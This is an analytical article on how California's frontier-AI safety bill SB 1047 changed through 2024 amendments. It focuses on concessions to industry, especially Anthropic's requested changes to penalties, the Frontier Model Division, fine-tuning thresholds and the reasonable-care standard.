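# Concessions to AI developers in California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and what they bought

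## SB 1047 as introduced, and the first changes to it (February to July 2024)

SB 1047 and SB 53 are two California bills on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models, general-purpose systems that a few companies spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Between the first draft of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53, Wiener dropped a planned regulator, softened and then removed new liability for harm, and narrowed developers' duties, shifting them towards disclosure. He often made these changes because AI companies or their investors had objected. SB 1047 as introduced was less far-reaching than its opponents claimed, but not quite as mild as Wiener described it.

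### The author, the sponsors and the route to the governor

Wiener first introduced SB 294, an "intent bill" that set out a purpose and an outline without binding rules, in September 2023. He told Lawfare that he published the outline only to collect comments from technology companies, investors, academics and activists. He introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024.

In California the legislator who carries a bill is its author, and a "sponsor" is an outside group that proposes or champions it. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for the hearing of 2 April, lists three sponsors for SB 1047. Encode Justice is a youth-led group on AI policy, and Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic power and inequality. The third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is the political arm of the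 Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that in May 2023 published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, companies of the kind the bill would regulate, had all signed it.

A California bill needs a majority in both the Senate and the Assembly. In each house it goes to one or more policy committees, then to an appropriations committee if it would cost the state money, and then to a floor vote of the whole house. It can be amended at every stage. Committee staff write a public analysis with proposed changes, and an author who refuses them risks losing the committee's vote. The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. In the Assembly, the bill tracker FastDemocracy records votes of 8–0 in the privacy committee on 18 June and 9–1 in the judiciary committee on 2 July, which left the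 appropriations committee and the floor vote for August.

The governor can then sign a bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned. The Legislature can override a veto only with two-thirds of each house, and it has not done so in more than four decades. Large majorities therefore gave Wiener little security. Opponents who lost every committee vote could still win by persuading the governor, who had until 30 September to act. Wiener thus had reason to keep bargaining with companies even though he had the votes to pass the bill.

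### Before harm, after harm, and in the open

The dispute involves three kinds of rule throughout. Suppose a company trains a powerful model and never checks whether it can help someone build a biological weapon. Under pre-harm enforcement, the state can penalise the company for skipping the check, even if nobody has been hurt. Under liability after harm, a court decides whether the company took enough care only after the weapon or some other disaster has caused harm, and the company pays if it did not. A disclosure rule requires the company to tell the state or the public what checks it runs. If it runs none, the pressure to do better comes from whoever reads the disclosure.

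California law already provided for liability after harm. The Civil Code makes people liable for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care, and Wiener stressed in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) that anyone harmed by a model of any size could already sue its developer. Most of what SB 1047 added was in the other two kinds of rule. Wiener also listed ideas he had rejected before any bargaining began: a state licence to release a model, automatic liability for damage, and a right for any member of the public to sue.

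### The February text

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it, applied to "covered models". A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or if one could reasonably expect it to match such a model on common benchmarks. No model then on the market met the first test. The most advanced had taken roughly a tenth of that computing power, according to the staff analysis for the June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The second test set no minimum size or price, so a later, cheaper model could qualify on performance alone.

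The bill aimed at "hazardous capabilities", meaning the ability to make any of four harms significantly easier to cause:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human;
- other threats of comparable severity.

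A capability counted even if it surfaced only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out.

Before training began, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which later drafts called the "limited duty exemption". To make one, it had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, with a margin for safety and an allowance for later modification. The most practical route was to determine that the new model would score lower on all relevant benchmarks than a model that plainly lacked such capabilities, or than one that already had a determination. The developer then certified its reasons to the state under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties.

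Before it could start training, a developer without the determination had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down fully, and follow "covered guidance", which included federal standards, the new regulator's guidance and industry best practice. It also had to write a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the company would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm. The protocol had to specify tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and state the conditions that would trigger a shutdown. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not train the model or, later, release it. Once a year a chief technology officer or someone more senior had to certify compliance, and the company had to report any safety incident within 72 hours.

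Developers would submit these papers to the Frontier Model Division, a new office within the state's Department of Technology. The division would review the certifications, advise the Attorney General on violations, publish summaries and anonymised incident reports, and charge developers fees to cover its costs. It could also issue standards with "more specific requirements" on developers' duties. Because the bill obliged developers to implement the division's guidance, this came close to rulemaking power. The February text thus required disclosure mainly to the regulator, and did not require companies to publish their safety protocols.

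Operators of large computing clusters also had duties, modelled on banks' "know your customer" checks. These applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, which at full capacity could perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. An operator whose customer bought enough capacity to train a covered model had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and internet addresses, assess whether the customer meant to deploy such a model, keep the records for seven years, and be able to carry out a full shutdown in an emergency. The bill also required public price lists from cluster operators and from developers that sold access to their models, protected whistleblowers, and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

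Only the Attorney General could enforce the main duties. A court could order a developer to stop, or even to delete a model, but only if there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Civil penalties didn't have this condition, and could reach 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. If those costs were $100 million, a company that skipped its safety protocol faced a first penalty of up to $10 million, even before any harm occurred. The short paragraph setting these penalties was the bill's means of enforcement before harm, and it drew much less public comment that summer than the words "perjury" and "shutdown".

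### Amendments from March to July

The early changes were small, and some eased the bill's demands on developers while others tightened them. Under the 20 March text, a developer that made a good-faith error about its determination counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the full duties. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on 16 April, renamed the determination and made it optional. It also narrowed covered guidance to official guidance and the practices of comparable developers, leaving out standards favoured by academics, non-profits or standards bodies. But it extended the penalty of perjury, which in February had applied only to the determination, to the annual certification as well.

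Public argument intensified after that. In his open letter of 20 May, Wiener wrote that start-ups, academics and open-source developers (in this debate, those who let anyone download and modify a model) had raised good-faith concerns, and that he was considering new definitions of covered and derivative models. He introduced new definitions on 5 June, in amendments he offered himself.

The largest change was a price test. In the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended that day, a covered model had to exceed 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million in computing power at average cloud prices. The amendment also removed the alternative test of matching performance. This addressed the start-ups' concerns, but it conceded more than it may seem to, because computing gets cheaper and a model of a given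 size drops out of the law once its price falls below $100 million, whatever it can do. Two weeks later, the privacy committee's staff noted that if cheap 10^26 models proved dangerous, only new legislation could bring them back under the law.

The same amendments lowered the standard of proof. The February bill had required developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. They now had to provide reasonable assurance of its absence, which under a new definition "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The change responded to the complaint that nobody can prove a negative about a model, which had some merit as a criticism of the February wording.

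Under the 16 May text, a developer would stay responsible for its model however much another company fine-tuned it (trained it further on new data). Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) counts this among the bill's real defects. Under the June text, a model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the original training computation no longer counted as a derivative of the original model.

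The privacy committee then rewrote much of the bill. Wiener accepted its amendments at the hearing on 18 June, according to the CalMatters transcript, and the new text appeared on 20 June. It replaced the 25 percent threshold with a fixed one of 3 × 10^25 operations. The two are nearly equal for a model just above the main threshold. For a model ten times larger, responsibility passes to the second company far sooner under the fixed threshold, which favours the original developer. The committee's staff were not sure that any threshold of this size made sense. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), but according to the company's documentation, a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. An original developer might therefore remain responsible for a model after changes vastly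 larger than those that could make it unsafe. The committee responded by letting the Frontier Model Division adjust the computing-power thresholds from 2027.

The bill's shutdown requirement was revised twice in June. The February text defined a full shutdown as stopping a model and all its copies on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person", without saying which person. A company that had released its model for download could reasonably ask how it was supposed to shut down copies on other people's computers. On 5 June Wiener limited the duty to machines that the original developer or a cluster operator controlled, and exempted models under standard open licences. The California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusions hard to interpret and insufficient. The 20 June text changed the definition to stopping "a covered model" and all derivatives "controlled by a developer".

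The Chamber also attacked the limited duty exemption as a catch-22, because a developer had to judge a model before training it but could learn what the model was capable of only by training it. The committee agreed with this criticism and removed the exemption. Every developer of a covered model now had to write a safety protocol and assess the model's risks, which was probably not what the Chamber wanted.

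Several other June changes made the bill stricter. Developers would need a third-party audit to use or release a model from 2028, whereas the earlier text had them arrange audits "as appropriate". The bill had also told developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The amendments prohibited such releases instead, since the staff thought that a company could satisfy "refrain" by trying its best. The amendments also closed a loophole that would have let a developer copy its own model to other machines and call the copy an exempt derivative. Because the division would now accredit auditors and set thresholds, the committee placed it under a five-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the AI industry and one for the open-source community.

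The bill covered fewer developers in early July than it had in February, but some of its requirements for the few it still covered were stricter. Until then, Wiener had mostly made concessions to people he had never meant to regulate.

### The sides by midsummer

Wiener told Fortune (2024) in July that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". His side consisted of the three sponsors and several prominent researchers who endorsed the bill, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. They mainly argued that rules would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm. The privacy committee's analysis quotes the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, on this point. Wiener added that the large laboratories had already promised the White House to do such testing, but that a promise can lapse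 when a company changes its leadership or faces stronger competition.

The large developers spoke partly through trade associations, and the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress all opposed the bill. Meta, which releases its models for download, also sent its own letter, which the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes. In it, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, argued that the bill would endanger open-source models, rely on standards that did not exist and fragment regulation between jurisdictions. Anthropic was talking to Wiener, and its requests shaped the August amendments.

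Start-up investors were the loudest opponents. Y Combinator, a San Francisco firm that funds and trains young companies, organised a letter signed by more than 140 founders of AI start-ups, according to Geek News Central's *Little Tech brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) launched a website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports its claim that the bill would let China take the lead in AI. The firm also wrote to Wiener, in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken the country's position. Both firms argued that legal risk deters small companies first.

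Y Combinator's best-known claim was that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The bill did attach a penalty of perjury to certifications, but Brookings explains that perjury in California requires a person to state willfully that something is true while knowing it to be false. Wiener, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), called the claim categorically false. He was right on the law, because a developer who honestly failed to foresee misuse would not have knowingly made a false statement. Brookings notes that some critics feared an ambitious prosecutor could use the clause in bad faith against a company, but also that perjury convictions are rare.

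Andreessen Horowitz maintained that developers would have to "prove" that nobody could use their models for the listed harms. In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely contrasts this with the bill's statement that reasonable assurance does not mean full or practical certainty. That statement was already in the text when the firm made its claim, so the claim was wrong about the bill as it stood in the summer of 2024. But Lovely goes too far in writing that the bill "only ever" asked for reasonable assurance, because until 5 June the exemption and the required tests depended on reasonably excluding the possibility of a hazard.

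The firm also claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning regardless of cost. Brookings treats this as a misreading, and for ordinary start-ups it was, because the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations is an enormous amount of fine-tuning. But the firm had found a real gap, since the June text set a dollar threshold for initial training and none for fine-tuning. Another argument was that companies would escape the law by leaving California, but by Wiener's account the bill covered any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was headquartered.

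Open-source advocates feared the "kill switch", the duty to shut down a model. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued that this duty would end open release because developers cannot control a model once they have released it. Wiener answered that the duty had never applied to models outside a developer's possession and that the June amendment had made this "crystal clear". The amended text was not entirely clear, because it put the words "controlled by a developer" next to derivatives but left "a covered model" unqualified. Brookings, which mostly defends the bill, concedes that the drafting could have confused readers. Legislators added the missing words in August.

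Members of Congress joined the debate late, and the most prominent were from Wiener's own party. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to him on 7 August that she rarely commented on state bills but felt obliged to comment on this one (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Other House Democrats objected that the bill required developers to follow testing guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, had not yet issued. Supporters replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill contained no such requirement and that the agency had issued guidance in July. The objection applied to earlier drafts, which had required developers to implement all covered guidance, including the agency's, but the June rewrite had deleted the definition of covered guidance.

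Wiener's own account was also flawed, on the provision that would soon matter most. He assured the two investment firms on 1 July that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". According to the privacy committee's summary of the text then in print, orders to stop or delete a model required harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General could "also recover a civil penalty" for a violation, and the summary does not mention harm as a condition for that penalty. Brookings likewise describes the bill before August as allowing suits over negligent safety practices alone. The bill still included the power to penalise negligence before a catastrophe when it reached the Assembly's appropriations committee, and Anthropic wanted it removed.

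## The August 2024 amendments and Anthropic's requests

On 23 July 2024 Hank Dempsey, who led Anthropic's work on state and local policy, wrote to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, chair of the appropriations committee that would take up SB 1047 in August. Anthropic (2024) headed the letter "support if amended". The company would not support the bill as it stood, would support it if legislators made all the changes it proposed, and "may or may not" support it if they made only some. Anthropic builds the kind of models the bill covered, so it was bargaining over its own obligations. It set out its proposed changes clause by clause, so anyone can check the bill against them.

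The committee sent the bill to the Assembly floor on 15 August with a long list of amendments. Wiener said in a statement that day that the amendments did not reflect "100% of the changes requested by Anthropic" but included a number of "very reasonable" ones, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. The new text appeared on 19 August, followed by a further revision on 22 August, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

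### Anthropic's case for deterrence

Anthropic accepted the bill's main premises. It wrote that models were in most cases not yet capable of catastrophic harm but probably would be in the near future, and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk. It supported what it called the bill's "safety core", the idea that frontier companies should have a safety protocol, describe it honestly to the public, and have a reason to make it work. Anthropic already had such a protocol, its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it tests each generation of models for dangerous capabilities and adds safeguards when a model crosses a risk threshold.

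Anthropic objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement. It thought this approach might suit a mature industry, but argued that AI safety researchers were still working out best practices and that the state could easily require the wrong ones. It said its own leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

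Under Anthropic's alternative, a company whose models cost more than $100 million to train would have to write and publish a protocol, but the state would neither prescribe nor enforce its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state would mainly check that companies published their protocols and did not misrepresent how far they followed them. After a catastrophe, a court would decide whether the protocol had fallen short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the harm. If it had, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model.

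The last step needs a defence, because courts do not usually hold toolmakers liable for their customers' crimes. Anthropic argued that if a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, the manufacturer is rightly not liable, because it had no realistic way to prevent this. An AI developer can train a model to refuse, so in Anthropic's view it has a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, an essay against the bill, uses nearly the same comparison for the opposite purpose, asking readers to imagine a 1984 law that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm that someone caused with a computer. Anthropic's distinction is a fair answer for models that a developer runs on its own machines, but it is weaker for models that anyone can download, because a user can train the refusals away.

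Anthropic claimed that deterrence would draw on developers' specialised knowledge and make a new agency unnecessary. It said deterrence would also appeal to people who doubted that catastrophic risks were real, because they could decline to guard against them "at their own peril". This last argument is the least convincing, since most of the peril would fall on other people. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns, and the catastrophes the bill addressed started at mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who supported the bill, warned in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* that lawsuits could take many years and that companies might simply gamble.

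Anthropic's doubts about detailed rules had some support in the bill's history. In June, the privacy committee had set a fine-tuning threshold that its staff was not fully confident in.

### What became of each request

The table compares the letter with the final text of the bill, which the California Legislature passed at the end of August.

| Anthropic's request | Its reason | Final text | Outcome |
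|---|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or unimplemented protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risk | Best practices are unsettled | Civil penalties on developers only for harm or imminent risk; court orders possible for any violation | Partly accepted |
| Leave the protocol's contents to the company | Companies need room to experiment | Long list of required contents | Refused |
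| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | A weak protocol should count against a company after a catastrophe | Four factors, "relevant but not conclusive" | Accepted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division; let the Government Operations Agency raise the threshold for covered models | A new regulator with a vague mandate would be unpredictable | Division abolished; agency may raise or lower the computing threshold, regulate audits and issue guidance | Partly accepted |
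| Drop uniform public price lists | Unrelated to catastrophes; possible side effects on markets | Dropped | Accepted |
| Drop customer checks by operators of computing clusters | They duplicate federal requirements | Kept | Refused |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Broad wording could encourage leaks of intellectual property | Still covers reports about any model that poses an unreasonable risk | Refused |
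| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | The rules could reach thousands of firms, even food vendors | Contractors need no reporting system of their own, but may not silence or punish staff | Partly accepted |
| Ask for less exact and repeatable tests | Training takes months, and methods change | Developer records repeatable tests before release, not before training | Partly accepted |
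| Remove a catch-22 that might block outside testing | A developer might have to test a model before outsiders could | Training and reasonable evaluation exempt | Accepted |
| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | Not essential to the bill's aims | Removed | Accepted |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from the listed harms | A matter for federal government | No exclusion, but safety duties give way where they conflict with a federal contract | Partly accepted |
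| Remove the catch-all for other harms of comparable severity | Too vague | Kept | Refused |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the division | The public deserves transparency | Developer publishes it and sends a copy to the Attorney General, who can demand the full version | Accepted |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Predictable, and spares smaller firms | More than $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Partly accepted |
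| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage of a few copies | Deletion destroys a costly asset | Deletion no longer listed; secure storage not adopted | Partly accepted |
| Extend the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days | A short deadline distracts staff during an incident | 72 hours | Refused |

If one divides the letter this way, legislators granted five of Anthropic's requests in full and seven in part, and refused five. Anthropic later told the governor that the bill had ended up "halfway" between its own version and the original. But the requests were not equally important. Legislators accepted much of what Anthropic asked on penalties and the new regulator, the two subjects the letter discussed at greatest length, but refused to let companies decide what a safety protocol should contain.

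A match between a request and an amendment does not prove that Anthropic caused the change. Much of the industry opposed the division, and Wiener had called it "toxic" in July, before the letter. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* attributes the end of the pricing rule to both start-ups and larger companies. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and naturally presented the amendments as improvements.

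### The end of the Frontier Model Division

Under the California Legislature's 3 July text, the division would have reviewed developers' papers, helped advise the governor on AI emergencies, and drafted model jury instructions. The August amendments removed the division and gave three of its powers to the Government Operations Agency, which already existed. The agency would have to do three things by January 2027 and every year after that: update the computing thresholds, issue binding regulations for auditors, and publish guidance on preventing unreasonable risks.

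As before, developers only had to "consider" the guidance. Anthropic had complained in its letter about this duty to consider documents that nobody had yet written. The amendments kept the duty but made a different agency the main state author of the guidance.

The Board of Frontier Models, which was to supervise the division, also survived and grew from five members to nine. The governor would fill the existing seats for the open-source community and industry, plus three new ones for experts in AI safety, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Speaker of the Assembly would appoint two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint the other two members. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, so an employee with shares in a covered developer could not take the industry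 seat. The board would have to approve every regulation and piece of guidance.

The amendments passed oversight of individual companies to the Attorney General, centralising enforcement in that office (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Developers would send the Attorney General their redacted protocols and audit reports, statements of compliance and incident reports. But the bill did not require anyone to review these documents each year or publish a summary, and it no longer provided fees to pay for specialist staff. To use the documents, the Attorney General would have had to pay for expertise from elsewhere in the budget. Losing this review and funding probably mattered more than losing the division's guidance, which the July text did not require developers to follow.

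### The threshold for fine-tuning

The August amendments added a minimum cost for fine-tuning, which Andreessen Horowitz had said the bill lacked. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model became a "developer", with all a developer's duties, only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. The agency could change the number of operations after 2027, but not the dollar amount.

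The $10 million floor would have changed little at first. At a price where 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, well above the floor. Once computing prices had fallen by about two-thirds, the floor would have started to exempt smaller companies from the law.

Anthropic had asked for a threshold that rose with the cost of training the original model. If a model cost $1 billion to train, another company would have had to spend $100 million fine-tuning it before responsibility passed to that company. The final text transferred responsibility at a much lower level of spending. On this point, Anthropic's proposal was more generous to companies that build on others' models, and less favourable to original developers like itself, than the version legislators adopted.

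Legislators also put the $10 million figure into the definition of a derivative, apparently by mistake. In the final text, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this meant that a copy fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one, so the original developer's duties towards derivatives did not cover it. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which explains the amended bill, describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model, which suggests that nobody intended the gap. The developer still had to consider in its testing how others might modify the model.

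### Penalties, court orders and a developer that skips its tests

The final bill kept the July penalty formula but added a condition. The Attorney General could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average cloud prices, for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for a later one. The violation now had to cause death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or pose an imminent risk or threat to public safety. As in July, these penalties applied only to violations on or after 1 January 2026.

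The amendments also changed the rule on court orders, in the opposite direction. The final text dropped the requirement of harm or imminent risk, along with the explicit references to shutdown and deletion, and allowed "injunctive or declaratory relief" for any violation. An injunction is an order to do something or to stop doing it, and declaratory relief is a ruling on what the law requires. Calvin explains that courts would then apply ordinary California law, which allows an injunction only against a wrongful act that threatens irreparable injury, a bar he called high but reachable.

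Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a model. In its protocol, the developer promises to test before release whether the model can help someone create a dangerous virus. The company is late for its launch, so it skips the tests and releases the model, and nobody is harmed.

Under the July text, the company has broken its duty to implement the protocol as written, and the Attorney General can sue for up to $20 million, or up to $60 million for a repeat violation. An officer who certified compliance knowing that the company had skipped the tests has also committed perjury. The Attorney General cannot obtain an order taking the model off the market unless the model poses an imminent risk.

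Under the final text the company has broken the same duty, but the Attorney General cannot make it pay a civil penalty for any violation, even a repeated one, that causes neither harm nor imminent risk. The state can ask a court to declare that the company broke the law, or to order it to run the tests and withhold the model until then. The state can also recover its legal costs. But if the company runs the overdue tests before the case reaches a judge, the court may have little left to order.

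The exception for imminent risk would rarely help the Attorney General, who would have to show that the release endangered the public. The best evidence of that would come from the tests the company had skipped, so a company that tested its model and found danger would be easier to penalise than one that never tested. An injunction could hurt more than a fine, though, because keeping a leading model off the market for a month might well cost its developer more than $20 million.

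Anthropic may not have asked for exactly this result. Its letter's summary limited enforcement before harm to "honesty and transparency", but the letter's detailed list would have let the state act against a "failure to develop, publish, or implement" a protocol. The company in the example failed to implement its protocol. The letter did not specify whether the state should respond with a fine or an order, so the Legislature may have given up a penalty that Anthropic could have accepted.

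The final bill did not allow fines for a developer that skipped its safety tests without causing harm, but two other groups could be fined even if no harm occurred. Operators of computing clusters that neglected their customer checks, such as recording a customer's identity, risked fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one. Auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke the audit rules also faced civil penalties. Penalties for related violations could total up to $10 million.

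Most public accounts were less precise about what had changed. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, though the state could ask a company to cease a dangerous operation. Marcus wrote that the bill could basically be used only after "something really bad" had happened. Both put the threshold for penalties too high, because the bill allowed penalties for harm to one person or to property, with no minimum amount. Consumer Watchdog, a Californian campaign group, was more accurate in writing that the Attorney General could now seek only an injunction before a catastrophe. The amendment also brought the bill closer to how Wiener had inaccurately described it to investors on 1 July.

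Critics who wanted stricter rules blamed the industry. The leaders of an advocacy group wrote in Tech Policy Press that business pressure had forced Wiener to "effectively erase" the bill's enforcement mechanisms and that requirements had become suggestions. The first claim is exaggerated but has a good deal of truth in it. The second is mostly wrong, because developers still had to write a protocol, follow it, and assess a model before release. Bruna de Castro e Silva, a specialist at the AI governance company Saidot, similarly argued in ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* that companies like Anthropic had shifted the focus away from strict testing before release. Developers still had a duty to test before release, but a company that ignored it no longer risked a fine unless harm or imminent risk followed.

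The bill's supporters were calmer. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz conceded that a few big compromises had weakened its protections "somewhat", but still called it the best light-touch bill anyone would get. He pointed out that a company that published no protocol would be breaking the law, and that the state could seek an injunction.

Losing the perjury penalty mattered less than the argument over it had suggested. Annual certifications became "statements of compliance", which a senior officer still had to sign. According to Tech Policy Press's bill tracker, civil penalties replaced criminal ones, but the final text contains no separate penalty for a false statement of compliance. Calvin points instead to existing law on false documents submitted to public agencies. An officer who lied would therefore still have taken a legal risk, but Y Combinator could no longer tell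 founders that the bill threatened them with prison for perjury.

### What grew stronger

Because no regulator would receive developers' documents, the final text required each developer to publish its protocol conspicuously, post an updated version within 30 days of any material change, and publish its audit reports. Developers could redact passages only to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that was confidential by law. The Attorney General could demand the unredacted documents, and the developer had to keep them for five years after the model went out of use. Anthropic had asked for publication of protocols but not of audit reports.

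Third-party audits would begin in January 2026, two years earlier than in the July text. The auditor would check whether the company had complied with all its safety duties, including following its own protocol, and would have access to unredacted material. The Government Operations Agency would set binding rules for auditors' independence and methods, whereas under the July text the division could only have advised them on best practice. The rules were not due until January 2027, so for the first year auditors would have followed what they considered best practice. In the example above, the public would most likely learn from an audit that the company had skipped its tests.

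Some definitions also became broader. The July text counted cyberattacks only where a model gave "precise instructions", and the final text added attacks that the model conducted itself. The July text also excused harm from publicly accessible information, while the final text excused it only if an ordinary person could reasonably get the information elsewhere. Calvin gives the example of a model that combines obscure papers on viruses into usable advice for a weapon, where the harm would no longer be excused merely because the papers were public.

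Calvin's list of changes includes the power to release whistleblowers' complaints to the public, but the July text already contained that power, and the August amendments added only a duty to redact sensitive information.

The amendments also narrowed other definitions. A model now had to "materially" enable a harm, so a developer would not be responsible for harm by an attacker who could have done the same without its model. The shutdown duty now clearly applied only to models under the developer's control, which resolved the open-source advocates' complaint about the June wording.

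### Reasonable assurance and reasonable care

The July version of SB 1047 required a safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that a developer who followed it would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The August version required the protocol to set out procedures that would satisfy the developer's duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model. Anthropic never explicitly asked for this change, but it criticised the assurance standard and framed its own liability proposal in terms of reasonable care. Brookings thinks the standard was probably removed partly because people misread "reasonable assurance" as a demand for certainty.

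Reasonable assurance depends on how confident anyone can be in the model, while reasonable care depends on how the developer behaved. The two standards require different things when good tests are inconclusive. A developer might run every test that its most careful competitors run and still neither find a dangerous capability nor rule one out. This can easily happen, because nobody yet knows how to draw out everything a large model can do. The developer has probably taken reasonable care in its testing, but it cannot honestly give an assurance, so it would have had to do more under the July text.

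So the new standard was less demanding, as Brookings also concluded. The difference was smaller than it looks, because the final text kept a separate ban on releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. A company could break that rule even if it had been careful. But the amendments softened this ban too, changing the July text's risk that the model "can" cause such harm to a risk that it "will".

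The argument for reasonable care was that courts understand it. Brookings notes that the standard has hundreds of years of precedent, while reasonable assurance was much less established. It expected the change to bring "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment". Marcus found the standard "somewhat weak" and feared that companies worth billions or trillions of dollars would easily defeat it in court.

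Brookings is probably right about rigour, but only partly right about certainty. Judges know how to explain reasonable care to a jury, and they have applied it to drivers, doctors and manufacturers. Those precedents do not establish how many tests for biological weapons a reasonable AI company runs. In the first cases, both sides would have relied on experts describing what other developers did.

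The bill offered some help with this by having courts consider the quality of the company's protocol, how closely the company had followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated and managed the risks. In the July version, these factors were mostly meant for model jury instructions, which the courts could have declined to adopt. The August amendments made them part of the statute. The comparison with other developers favoured companies with well-developed protocols, and Anthropic, by its own account, had written the industry's first. The comparison could also have protected a company whose competitors were all equally careless, but because the factors were "not conclusive", a court could still find that the whole industry had done too little.

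Because the Attorney General could no longer seek civil penalties from a developer before harm or imminent risk, most disputes about reasonable care would have reached court only after someone had been injured. California's negligence law already applied the same standard in those cases. The bill added a list of factors for the court to consider, a public prosecutor who could sue alongside the victims, and a penalty of up to 10 or 30 percent of the cost of the computing power.

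## Anthropic's qualified support and the veto (August to September 2024)

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom on 21 August 2024, six days after the appropriations committee softened SB 1047. He judged that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was "not certain of this". The letter listed points for and against the bill and did not ask Newsom to sign it. Some accounts described firmer support than Amodei had expressed. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* opens by reporting that the company had "announced its support". Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a blog post that tells the supporters' side, says Anthropic came out "in support" after Wiener took its feedback into account.

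### Amodei's letter to the governor

Amodei saw three benefits, two of which had appeared in the July letter. The bill would make companies be honest about their safety protocols, which some still lacked and others kept vague, and it would tie liability to a protocol's quality. Third, both rules would push companies to spend money on the science of reducing risk as well as on making models more capable. He thought serious misuse might become possible within one to three years, and he called the burden of complying "feasible" for companies like his.

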